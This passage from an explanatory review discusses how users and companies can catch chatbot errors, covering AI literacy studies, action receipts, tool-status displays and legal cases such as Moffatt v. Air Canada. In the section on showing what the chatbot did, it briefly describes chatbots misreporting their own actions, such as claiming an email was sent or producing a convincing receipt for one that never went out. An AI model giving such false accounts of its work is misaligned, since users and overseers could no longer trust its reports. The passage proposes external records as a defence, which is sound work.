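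Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge, attitudes and thinking habits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores. Other measures of AI literacy should also be read with caution. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model during its training later rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 against 51.4), but a higher self-rating doesn't show that someone can recognise a faulty reply. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues note that the evidence for AI training for teachers also comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

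Bad advice can still mislead people after long training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either flawed or error-free suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who received flawed suggestions reasoned significantly less well about invented patients. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

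In experiments by Jones and colleagues, practice with feedback taught people how often an advisor was right but did not clearly help them recognise its false claims.

### Showing what the chatbot did

Users can't learn to tell from a chatbot's claim alone whether it sent an email, but the company's software can record whether it did. A tool-status display would show which tools the chatbot has now and whether each one worked. An action receipt would record the details of a completed action. For an email, it would give the time, the recipient and a link to the sent message. The software that sends the email has to create the receipt, because a language model can write a convincing one for an email that never went out. The user would then see evidence from outside the chatbot without having to search for it.

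No experiment appears to have tested either aid with lay users. The panel in Law and colleagues' study is the nearest equivalent, but it documents calculations, not actions such as sending messages. Other findings suggest how receipts could fail:

- Users may not notice that a receipt is missing, just as some people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered an AI label they had never seen. "Page not opened" would therefore be safer than a blank space.
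- Many people don't open source links, so a receipt should show the important facts without a click.
- A receipt for opening a page proves nothing about the summary, but it could make the summary seem more trustworthy.

Companies can also describe their products' abilities accurately. A display that reads the current settings can stay correct when tools change, while a general help page goes out of date. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation may warn users about errors while advertising the same tool as reliable. They cite the $193,000 penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on DoNotPay for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

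Companies have a commercial reason to avoid aids that expose mistakes. Nahar and colleagues found that search results lowered people's opinion of the system by revealing its errors. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw the panel rated the chatbot less reliable (0.77) than people who saw the code did (1.80 on the same scale).

None of the aids has good evidence on every outcome that matters.

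| Aid | Catching faulty replies | Keeping sound replies | Cost to the user | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify | Better on one of two tasks | No clear change | Very little time | Untested |
| Descriptions of typical failures | Mixed | People relied more on the AI | A sentence on each difficult item | Untested |
| Links to sources | Better | Better | 11 to 30 seconds a question | Untested |
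| Panel with errors in red | Wrong claims seemed less accurate | Correct claims seemed more accurate | Reading a panel for each claim | Untested |
| Short literacy text | No clear change | Worse | About four minutes | Untested |
| Two-hour workshop | Promising, but measured indirectly | Unclear | Two hours | Seen after two days |
| Receipts and tool status | Untested | Untested | Unknown | Untested |

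### Dividing the work between users and companies

One reason to teach a general skill is that a person may use one chatbot at work, another on a phone and a third on an airline's website, and a display in one product doesn't help with the others. A skill can also help with errors that the company behind a chatbot has not found. Yazan and colleagues conclude that scepticism and digital literacy help people reach the right answer when a chatbot is wrong. But trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong, so teaching distrust alone would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

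Better models do not remove the need for skill either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people used chatbots to assess invented medical cases. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Much of this gap came from how people and chatbots interacted. Teaching users might reduce it, and so might designing chatbots to ask better questions.

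However, even people with professional training and strong reasons to check miss errors. By May 2026, one database cited in the review listed 1,434 legal cases involving material that AI had invented, and courts have penalised lawyers for submitting it. A tenant has less training and time than a lawyer. The review also cites evidence that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, partly because it seems magical to them. They may therefore be less inclined to check its answers, even though they have more need to.

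Users also lack information that companies have. Even a former OpenAI employee had to ask the company whether ChatGPT could have reported Allan Brooks's conversation. People should not have to investigate such claims when the product could display the facts.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

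Users will still have to check some things themselves. A company can record that its chatbot opened a page about rental deposits, but the company may not know that the tenant lives in a different city from the one the page covers.
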